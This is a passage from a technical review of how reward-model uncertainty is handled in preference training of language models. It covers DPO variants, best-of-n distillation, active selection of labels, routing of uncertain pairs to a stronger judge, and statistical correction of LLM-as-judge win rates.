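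The multiplicative version also doesn't work quite as its developers intend. The factor $e^{u/\tau}$ is above 1 and multiplies the gradient as well as the implicit reward, so uncertain answers get larger updates than certain ones at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are 0. With a factor of 1.3 for both answers, about the average in the best run, updates stay larger than they would be without the factor until the implicit margin reaches roughly 1.1. DPO had barely improved on the starting policy, so faster early learning may explain some of the gain.

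*TUR-DPO* (2026) also puts uncertainty in the DPO margin, but with the opposite sign to Houliston and colleagues' additive version. It adds a reward difference to the margin, and the reward falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose the implicit margin is 0 and only the chosen answer is uncertain, by an amount that shifts the margin by 1. The size of the update is then proportional to 0.50 in ordinary DPO, 0.27 in the additive version and 0.73 in TUR-DPO. TUR-DPO also weights each pair, but the weight would have to be small on such pairs for the policy to learn less from them.

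Weighting some comparisons more heavily can change which answer DPO favours. *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexist posts, duplicates pairs on which at least five of six annotators agreed, turning 5,536 pairs into 8,984 training examples. In a toy experiment in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three answers had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy had only one adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and five of each other pair, the best answer ended up with the lowest probability, 21%, and the average reward fell from 1 to 0.895, even though all the comparisons were correct. A language model is far more flexible, but it can't set every answer's probability independently either.

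### Self-training on the more certain pairs

In self-training, the policy generates its own answers and a reward model turns them into new preference pairs, so scoring errors can build up over rounds. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a classifier that takes both answers and predicts whether the reward model ordered them correctly. The classifier runs ten times on each pair with different dropout masks. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Like the epistemic term in the variance decomposition, it is 0 if every prediction is 0.5 and grows as the predictions disagree.

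The team favoured the more certain pairs when choosing training data for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, was 13.0%, compared with 9.1% for DPO and 10.8% for self-training without the classifier. The gains on maths were very small. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 88.3% with DPO to at most 88.6% on GSM8K, and from 55.0% to 55.7% on MATH.

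Choosing the pair with the largest score margin is simpler and might achieve much of this. In a test with known labels, choosing pairs by certainty reduced the share of wrong labels by more than 20% compared with random selection, but by only a little over 3% compared with the largest-margin rule. The team didn't train a policy on the largest-margin pairs. They also didn't train one on an equally large random selection, and neither did Lou and colleagues in their iterative DPO experiment.

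The published loss appears to contain a mistake. It gives the original label a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the reversed label a weight of $\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the pair's probability of selection. Since $P$ is at most 1, $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, and with thousands of pairs $P$ is so small that $\alpha$ is close to 1. A policy trained with this loss would learn to prefer the rejected answers. The experiments presumably used a different formula, because this one is very unlikely to have produced the reported gains.

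### Learning which labels to distrust

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate each label's reliability without a separate reward model. Each pair has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of its label is

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to that label. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 training reverses the label. The method starts from a policy trained with DPO. It then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy, with a penalty that keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

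A single label gives limited evidence of whether it has been flipped, especially when the comparison is close. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true margin $d$ will misjudge whether a label is flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 12% at a margin of 2 and 38% at 0.5. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs requires margins of about $\log n$. For 100,000 pairs, that is a margin of 11.5, or a predicted preference of 99.999%.

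In a language-model experiment, the team flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. The policy's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose. It was higher than the win rate of DPO trained on the unflipped labels and matched that of the strongest recent alternative. Most of the corrections were to flipped labels.

As with ensembles, testing with randomly flipped labels favours the method. If most annotators overrate long answers, their labels match the initial policy and keep a weight of 1. If 10% of annotators sincerely want something different, their labels may look like mistakes, and the method would then reduce or reverse the influence of real disagreement.

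### Best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to write in one attempt what best-of-n sampling would have selected from $n$. In Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, the target for answers that hardly ever repeat is

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,u(y)^{n-1},$$

where $u(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. With $n = 16$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes almost 14 times as likely, while a median answer practically disappears. The same policy is optimal under the KL-regularised objective with reward $\log u(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$.

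The target depends only on how one reward model ranks the answers, so it doesn't reflect how much higher the winning answer scores or whether an ensemble of reward models would agree. The practical version, J-BOND, compares each answer with two others and gives a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.8, if the answer scores lower than both, and 0 otherwise.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes overoptimisation less likely. Ranks do limit the effect of extreme scores, because a padded answer that scores 20 gains no more than if it had narrowly come first. But using ranks can't correct a wrong ranking, and repeated distillation makes a wrong ranking more harmful. Each round of best-of-2 distillation that starts from the latest policy doubles the effective $n$, so nine perfect rounds are equivalent to best-of-512. In the earlier example with a worthless top 1%, expected quality would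 then be 0.01.

In experiments with Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at the same KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four KL-penalty strengths. The reward came from the same reward model used in training, so the comparison measures how efficiently each method raised that model's scores, not whether the scores were right. Google also used J-BOND for the released Gemma 1.1 models.

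*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) recasts repeated best-of-n as a game between policies and develops a more efficient algorithm for finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. WIND (win rate dominance) converts two scores into 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so it too uses only one reward model's ranking. The game would also work with probabilities. On the doubtful pair, three reward models score the chosen answer higher, one scores the two answers equally and one scores the chosen answer lower, so a developer could enter 0.7 instead of 1. Ensemble disagreement would then affect training, though the policy's output would still not indicate it.

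### What the trained policy retains

Training on uncertain rewards can make a policy more cautious without preserving information about the uncertainty. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and $\beta = 1$. In one case, all five reward models score the first answer 1 point higher than the second. In another, the differences are −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, and an uncertainty penalty reduces their mean from 2 to 1. Ideal training produces the same policy in both cases, and it writes the first answer 73% of the time. Nobody could tell from this policy whether the reward models had agreed. The same is true of policies trained on the single effective reward that Hahami and colleagues derive, and of policies that production pipelines train by distilling a teacher's token probabilities.

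Keeping several policies preserves more information about uncertainty, because a developer can measure how much they disagree. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies with DPO, centres their implicit rewards, and gives each answer the lowest one. Ignoring the centring, the combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it. Distilling the combined policy into one model would remove the disagreement between members.

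*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that retains some reward uncertainty. The method draws a reward function at random from a distribution, has the policy write $n$ answers, and counts only the one that scores highest under that function. The policy therefore benefits from writing answers that suit different reward functions. If $m$ reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different answer, the best policy writes each of those answers with probability $1/m$.

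With unequal probabilities, the result depends on $n$. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only the first of two answers is good and a 40% chance that only the second is. Maximising $0.6\,(1-(1-p)^n) + 0.4\,(1-p^n)$ over the probability $p$ of writing the first answer gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

With $n = 2$ the policy produces the first answer 60% of the time, which matches the reward uncertainty exactly. With $n = 16$ it does so 51% of the time. Ordinary training on the mean reward, without a KL penalty, would always choose the first answer.

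Sampling such a policy repeatedly could therefore reveal doubt about which answer is best, but not about how good that answer is. If every plausible reward function gives the highest score to the same answer, but for some that score is 1 and for others 5, the policy produces that answer every time. Varied answers also don't always indicate doubt, because several may be equally good, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

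A developer could test how much reward uncertainty a policy retains by training one policy on an ensemble's mean reward and another on its distribution of rewards, then sampling both on new prompts. If the second policy retains the uncertainty, its answers should vary most on prompts where the reward models disagree about the best answer, and this variation should correlate with the disagreement more closely than the first policy's does. Some prompts would need to have several equally good answers, to separate reward uncertainty from ordinary variety.

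## Using uncertainty to decide which answers need another judgement

Penalties, filters and weights use the judgements a developer already has, but the developer can also pay for another one. This option makes uncertainty estimates useful even to a risk-neutral developer, who can ignore a reward's variance only if nobody will learn more about that reward.

### What one more label is worth

Answer A from the earlier example has scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from five reward models, which all score answer B close to 1.7. If A's true reward is equally likely to be any of its five scores and B's is exactly 1.7, a risk-neutral developer who must choose now picks A, with an expected reward of 2.0.

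Suppose an expert can find out A's true reward. If it is 2, 3 or 4, the developer keeps A and the expert's work changes nothing. If it is 0 or 1, the developer switches to B and gains 1.7 or 0.7. The expected gain is (1.7 + 0.7)/5 = 0.48, so the expert is worth hiring at any price below 0.48 in units of reward. In general, the value of a label is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[r_y \mid \text{label}]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[r_y].$$

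*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) defines the value of a preference query in the same way, for an agent choosing between actions.

The developer would learn less from an ordinary comparison than from the expert. If an annotator's choice between A and B follows the Bradley-Terry model, B wins about 45% of the time. When B wins, A's expected reward drops to 1.13 and the developer switches away from A. The comparison is worth 0.26, so if either judgement costs 0.3, the developer should hire the expert but not the annotator.

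A wide spread does not guarantee that a label is valuable. The alternative in each row below is still B, worth 1.7.

| Scores for the uncertain answer | Mean | Value of learning its true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.14 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2 | 0 |

The top three rows have the same variance. In the third row, every reward model gives the answer a low score, so finding out exactly how bad it is cannot change which answer is chosen.

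These figures cover only one decision. A label that also trains the reward model can improve its scores on thousands of other prompts, and that benefit is much harder to calculate. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied agents that must accept a penalty to see a reward. They note that calculating the exact value of that information is intractable even for an agent choosing repeatedly among a few fixed options. Practical systems therefore use shortcuts, such as requesting a label whenever an uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold.

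### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a judge that takes few resources to run request further guidance when needed, which requires its uncertainty to be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for reinforcement learning.

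Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the difference $g$ between their rewards. They trained it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons. Its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the whole pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix like the one for a Bayesian linear head. The features describe pairs, so the arbitrary offsets that distort the spread of single-answer scores do not arise. If $u$ is below a threshold, training uses $g/u$. If it is above, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

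Routing does not depend on how close the two answers are. A pair with $g$ near zero but low $u$ stays with the reward model, because Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to add little where people disagree.

They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
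|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while the judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. The router sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge and got 86% of the improvement that judging every pair would have given.

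The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so equal numbers of calls don't take equal time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, and sending it a random 42.5% took 541. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave the better result, 90.6% against 89.1%, but the lead is 1.5 points instead of the 2.4 in the table.

Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with a method similar to GRPO, using four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. With the lowest threshold, the router sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, or 21,363 calls. Their hosted judge could handle 200 requests a minute, so these calls would take under two hours, compared with almost ten hours to judge all the pairs. The policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. The win rate was 28.5% with random routing, which used 20,474 calls, and 28.1% without a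 judge.

The router also beat random routing at the two higher thresholds on Arena-Hard and at all three on AlpacaEval 2.0, though random routing did better once on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. These differences are small and reported without margins of error. One result suggests those margins could be large. Random routing with 7,523 calls scored 26.5% on Arena-Hard, worse than using no judge, yet better verdicts on 6% of the pairs should not make a policy worse. Either results vary by a point or two between runs, or the judge's verdicts disrupt training because the system treats each one as nearly certain and so gives it more weight than most of the reward model's own predictions.

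The router sent about a quarter of the benchmark pairs to the judge, and at the same threshold it sent only 6.6% of the pairs in training. The policy's answers may have been more familiar to the reward model than the benchmarks were. But they would also look familiar if the policy had found errors that the features do not reveal, and the router would then leave those errors uncorrected.

The judge's verdicts did not update the reward model, so each uncertain pair needs a new call to the judge, even if it resembles earlier ones. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the training data, which would turn routing into active learning.

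### Choosing which answers to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label. Early results for language reward models were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble's uncertainty to select 4,096 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly selected comparisons. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

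Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got much better results by also letting the ensemble choose among newly generated answers. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and an ensemble of ten small heads picked two for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for human raters. The team tried two rules that use uncertainty:

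- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most between the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one head at random and takes its favourite answer, then repeats this with other random heads until it has a different answer.

Double Thompson sampling matched the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. Infomax did well at first but then fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers already known to be poor, like the one in the third row of the table of label values. The team measured quality by best-of-100 sampling with the learned reward model and did not train a policy.

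*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) showed that savings are possible with real human labels too. Selecting a large batch by uncertainty alone picks many near-duplicates, because the ensemble is uncertain about all of them for the same reason, so the paper's selection rule adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. The rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data on which the earlier ensemble had failed, and 68% fewer on news summaries. These figures are based on how well the reward model predicts preferences, not on the quality of a trained policy.

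Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, a rule chose two of the answers, and a language-model judge labelled the pair. The team then used each finished dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. A perfect score is 1.

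| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS: a plausible best and a plausible worst answer | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
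| A strong and a weak Qwen model, always the same two | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or DRTS produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match its performance with the full dataset. The methods reduce labelling but not computation, since the team still generated all 30 answers to every prompt.

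It is less clear how much of this gain comes from uncertainty. Selecting purely for uncertainty produced a worse policy than selecting at random. The best policy came from always pairing responses from the same strong and weak models, which requires no labels or uncertainty estimates. DPO evidently needs a large gap in quality between the two responses. None of the nine rules compared picks the pair with the largest gap between the reward model's mean scores, which would be the obvious control.

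*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Gemini Nano study, reports that infomax worked well. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and its reward model together, updating both after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched the win rate of a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Some of this reduction comes from the frequent updates, which also helped a version without uncertainty estimates. The team projected a thousandfold reduction by extrapolating to a million labels, far beyond the data. The same simulated rater produced both the labels and the final win rates.

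The results probably differ because the two systems use the labelled pair differently. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO trains the policy directly on that pair, and the policy learns little from two answers of uncertain but similar quality. Asghari and colleagues use the label to correct the reward model, then train the policy mostly on other pairs, each with one answer of high predicted reward and one of low. Their candidates also come from the policy as it improves, so infomax should waste fewer labels on poor answers.

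Active selection is not always worth the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that it gave no consistent gain over choosing pairs at random in online DPO, although each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The selection rule used the entropy of the policy's answers, not the uncertainty of a reward model, so this finding does not directly contradict the other results. Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B.

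### Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it

Optimism about an uncertain answer is useful only when someone will check the answer, so a developer can reasonably ask annotators to judge answer A while withholding it from users.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) covers both situations with one training objective. It adds a term to the reward model's loss that depends on how much reward the best policy could earn under that model. The term's sign is +1 when new labels keep arriving and −1 when the dataset is fixed, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well. Both give B a reward of 1.7, but one gives A a reward of 4 and the other gives it 0. With the positive sign, training favours the function that gives A the higher reward, so the policy writes A and annotators soon find out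 whether A deserves it. With the negative sign, training favours the other function and the policy writes B.

Penalising uncertain answers during training conflicts with collecting labels for them if a single policy serves both aims. The penalties make uncertain answers rarer, so a developer who labels only the penalised policy's output will hardly ever learn that some of those answers were good. Collecting labels may therefore need its own sampling method. Asghari and colleagues do this on a small scale by sampling from the five most likely tokens at each step when they collect labels, and always taking the most likely one when they evaluate the policy.

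### Labels wasted on disagreement

Uncertainty is a good guide to which pairs to label only if more labels would reduce it. Suppose a pool contains 2,000 pairs on which people split evenly, and every reward model in an ensemble correctly predicts 0.5. It also contains 500 pairs on which people agree, but half of the reward models predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5 for all 2,500 pairs. If a developer can collect 500 labels and chooses the pairs with average predictions closest to 0.5, about 400 of the labels will go to the evenly split pairs, and the reward models will still predict 0.5 for those pairs afterwards. If the developer instead ranks pairs by how much the reward models disagree, all 500 labels will go to the pairs on which people agree, where they can show which reward models are right.

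Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, argued for distinguishing epistemic from total uncertainty in active learning generally. The distinction matters especially for preferences because annotators often disagree. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement at 60% to 75%, and when they replaced epistemic with total uncertainty in their selection rule, the reward model learned much more slowly. Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement between people was masking the epistemic uncertainty when they selected pairs with predicted preference probabilities nearest 0.5.

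Measuring epistemic uncertainty separately does not guarantee success. Their ensemble did so and still failed to beat random selection. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which includes emotion labelling, selection by epistemic uncertainty collapsed, while random selection and selection by total entropy stayed stable. The same model's aleatoric estimates did track how often annotators disagreed about each emotion, so an estimate can identify disagreement well and still be a poor guide to what to label next.

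Some disagreement would disappear if the prompt were clearer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements between annotators into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as underspecified prompts and differences in response style, not random mistakes. If annotators split over a long and a short summary because the prompt gave no length, more votes will only measure the split more precisely, but asking for a two-sentence summary might let a single vote settle it.

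## Uncertainty in evaluation

After training, developers often compare the new policy with the old one by running both on several hundred prompts or more and having a language-model judge pick the better answer to each. The resulting win rate contains two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because a different set of prompts would have given a different result, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. There is also judge error, because the judge sometimes disagrees with people about which answer is better. If its mistakes favour one policy, they bias the win rate, and adding prompts does not remove that bias.

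### What a 55% win rate can mean

Suppose a judge recognises 80% of the new policy's true wins and 70% of its true losses, with human preference as the truth. If the two policies are equally good, the judge reports a win rate of

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55,$$

because it counts 30% of the losses as wins. On 1,000 prompts, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 52% to 58%, so the new policy seems to have won. On 10,000 prompts it runs from 54% to 56%, and the false conclusion looks even safer.

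Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo the bias with a 1978 formula for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's win rate, $q_1$ is the share of true wins it recognises and $q_0$ the share of true losses. Here the result is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. At 0.5, a real improvement of 10 points raises the reported win rate by only 5. The correction has to double that change, and it doubles the sampling error too. Even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the margin of error on 1,000 prompts grows from 3.1 points to 6.2.

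In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates from human labels, which adds two more terms:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

The test has $n$ prompts, and people have labelled $m_1$ wins and $m_0$ losses. With 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, the margin is 13.4 points, so the interval runs from 37% to 63%. Raising $n$ to 10,000 reduces the margin only to 12.1 points, because the extra prompts shrink only the first term.

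If those 200 labels came from a random sample of prompts, the developer could count the wins among them without using a judge. The margin would then be 6.9 points, about half as wide. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction does better than counting. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, its accuracy has to exceed about 85%, even with unlimited test prompts. None of the seven judges they tested met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

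### Many automatic verdicts and a few human labels

The screening formula uses the human labels only to assess the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them as evidence about the win rate. It takes the judge's win rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled set. For example, suppose the win rate is 55% on 1,000 prompts according to the judge, and on 200 labelled prompts it is 54% according to the judge and 49% according to people. The judge's average error is then 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 50%.

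A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the win rate according to people on the labelled prompts, and the bracket compares the judge's win rates on the two sets. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value for the example judge is 0.42. The table applies the published variance formulas to this judge, with 1,000 test prompts and 200 random human labels.

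| Method | Centre of the estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | 55% | ±3.1 points |
| Screening formula | 50% | ±13.4 |
| PPI | 50% | ±7.6 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.2 |

The judge's 1,000 verdicts narrow the interval about as much as 53 extra human labels would. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this saving. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ labels among $N$ prompts, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the judge's and people's verdicts, the labels are worth

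$$\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}.$$

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, the point at which each label is as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge, but not when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The example judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.25.

Adding a real LLM judge can make an estimate less precise than using human votes alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled set and repeated the split 1,000 times. The raw judge's 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in some cases and nearly always did in others, depending on whether the judge's bias happened to cancel out. PPI++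 intervals contained it about as often as they should, with widths of 0.27 to 0.30, while the screening formula gave widths of 0.76 to 0.96. But the usual formula for the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives a width of only about 0.23 to 0.26, which is narrower than either method achieved with the judges.

### Using more than the most likely verdict

A more accurate judge would save more labels, and using more of the judge's output may improve its accuracy. A judge that scores an answer 4 out of 5 also assigns probabilities to 3 and 5, which most evaluations ignore. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the most likely score with the mean of the distribution in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

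Using the mean of a judge's score distribution instead of its most likely score can improve accuracy mainly by breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean picked the right answer in 72% of those ties, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 4.0-point rise in accuracy, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Lowering each mean by a measure of the distribution's downside spread added only another 0.4 points. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise notes that a sampled yes-or-no verdict discards most of the ranking information in the probabilities behind it.

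The method works less well with judges that reason in writing first. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), this happens because the judge reaches its decision in the written reasoning, and the verdict only copies it. To measure such a judge's uncertainty, a developer would have to sample the reasoning several times.

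*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the full distributions of six small judges, with weights that depend on the example. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.341 for a demanding baseline that used whichever single judge turned out best for each combination. The interval for that gain included zero. With six more combinations, the average gain was 0.039 and more clearly positive, though some combinations share the same examples. The learned weights may account for some of the gain, so the result does not isolate the value of keeping the distributions.

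A full distribution over scores also cannot correct a systematic error. For example, a judge strongly biased toward long answers will put nearly all its probability on the wrong score when a long answer is poor.

### When the judge is harder on one model

Reusing old human labels saves money, but PPI and the screening formula then need different assumptions. Suppose the labels come from an earlier policy whose true win rate was 30%, and the example judge would have reported 45%, an error of 15 points. PPI would subtract those 15 points from the judge's 55% for the new policy and give 40%, although the true figure is 50%. Lee and colleagues point out that the screening formula still gives 50%, provided that the judge's accuracy on wins and its accuracy on losses are each the same for both policies.

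A judge model can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Youden's J, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
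|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Screening formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The estimated difference already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it almost three times as large by dividing it by about 0.38. PPI++ gave the correct sign, but its interval still did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ before sharing any labels.

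A judge can agree closely with people and still have this problem. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge scores their answers perfectly except that it adds 1 point to every answer from one of them. If true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.995 with human scores across all answers. But with 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is only 0.22 points, so the judge's scores show a highly significant gap between the models. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of such false findings was highest where several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call almost perfect.

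Judge bias can also hide a real gain. Arawjo simulated a change that made answers shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, and a judge that favors long answers. The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, but its scores showed a difference of −0.08 between the two versions. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI++ estimated a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

If a judge is too strict by the same amount with every model, the error cancels when the models are compared. The error matters only when someone compares scores from different judges. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) scored agents with a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge. On one measure, the judges' average scores for the different agent configurations had a correlation of 0.98, although Gemini's scores were 0.134 points lower on average.

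### When training and evaluation share an error

A judge is especially likely to treat a trained policy's answers differently from other answers, because training has selected for answers that a reward model scores highly. If the judge makes similar errors to the reward model, it will overrate those answers too.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normal, each with variance 1. With 16 answers, the winner's true quality is 1.25 above average, while the reward model scores it 2.50 above. Now let a separate evaluator score the winner, with errors of the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with the reward model's errors. The average gain it reports is

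$$1.25\,(1+\rho).$$

An evaluator whose errors are independent of the reward model's gives 1.25, the correct value. One whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's gives 1.88, and the reward model itself gives 2.50. All three are equally accurate on ordinary answers, so testing them on held-out pairs would not show which one to trust. Human labels would show this only if people judged the selected answers.

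Some of the earlier experiments, including those by Houliston and colleagues and by Sessa and colleagues, have this weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies showed an extra decline when PaLM 2 evaluated them, which is the most direct evidence that the weakness matters.

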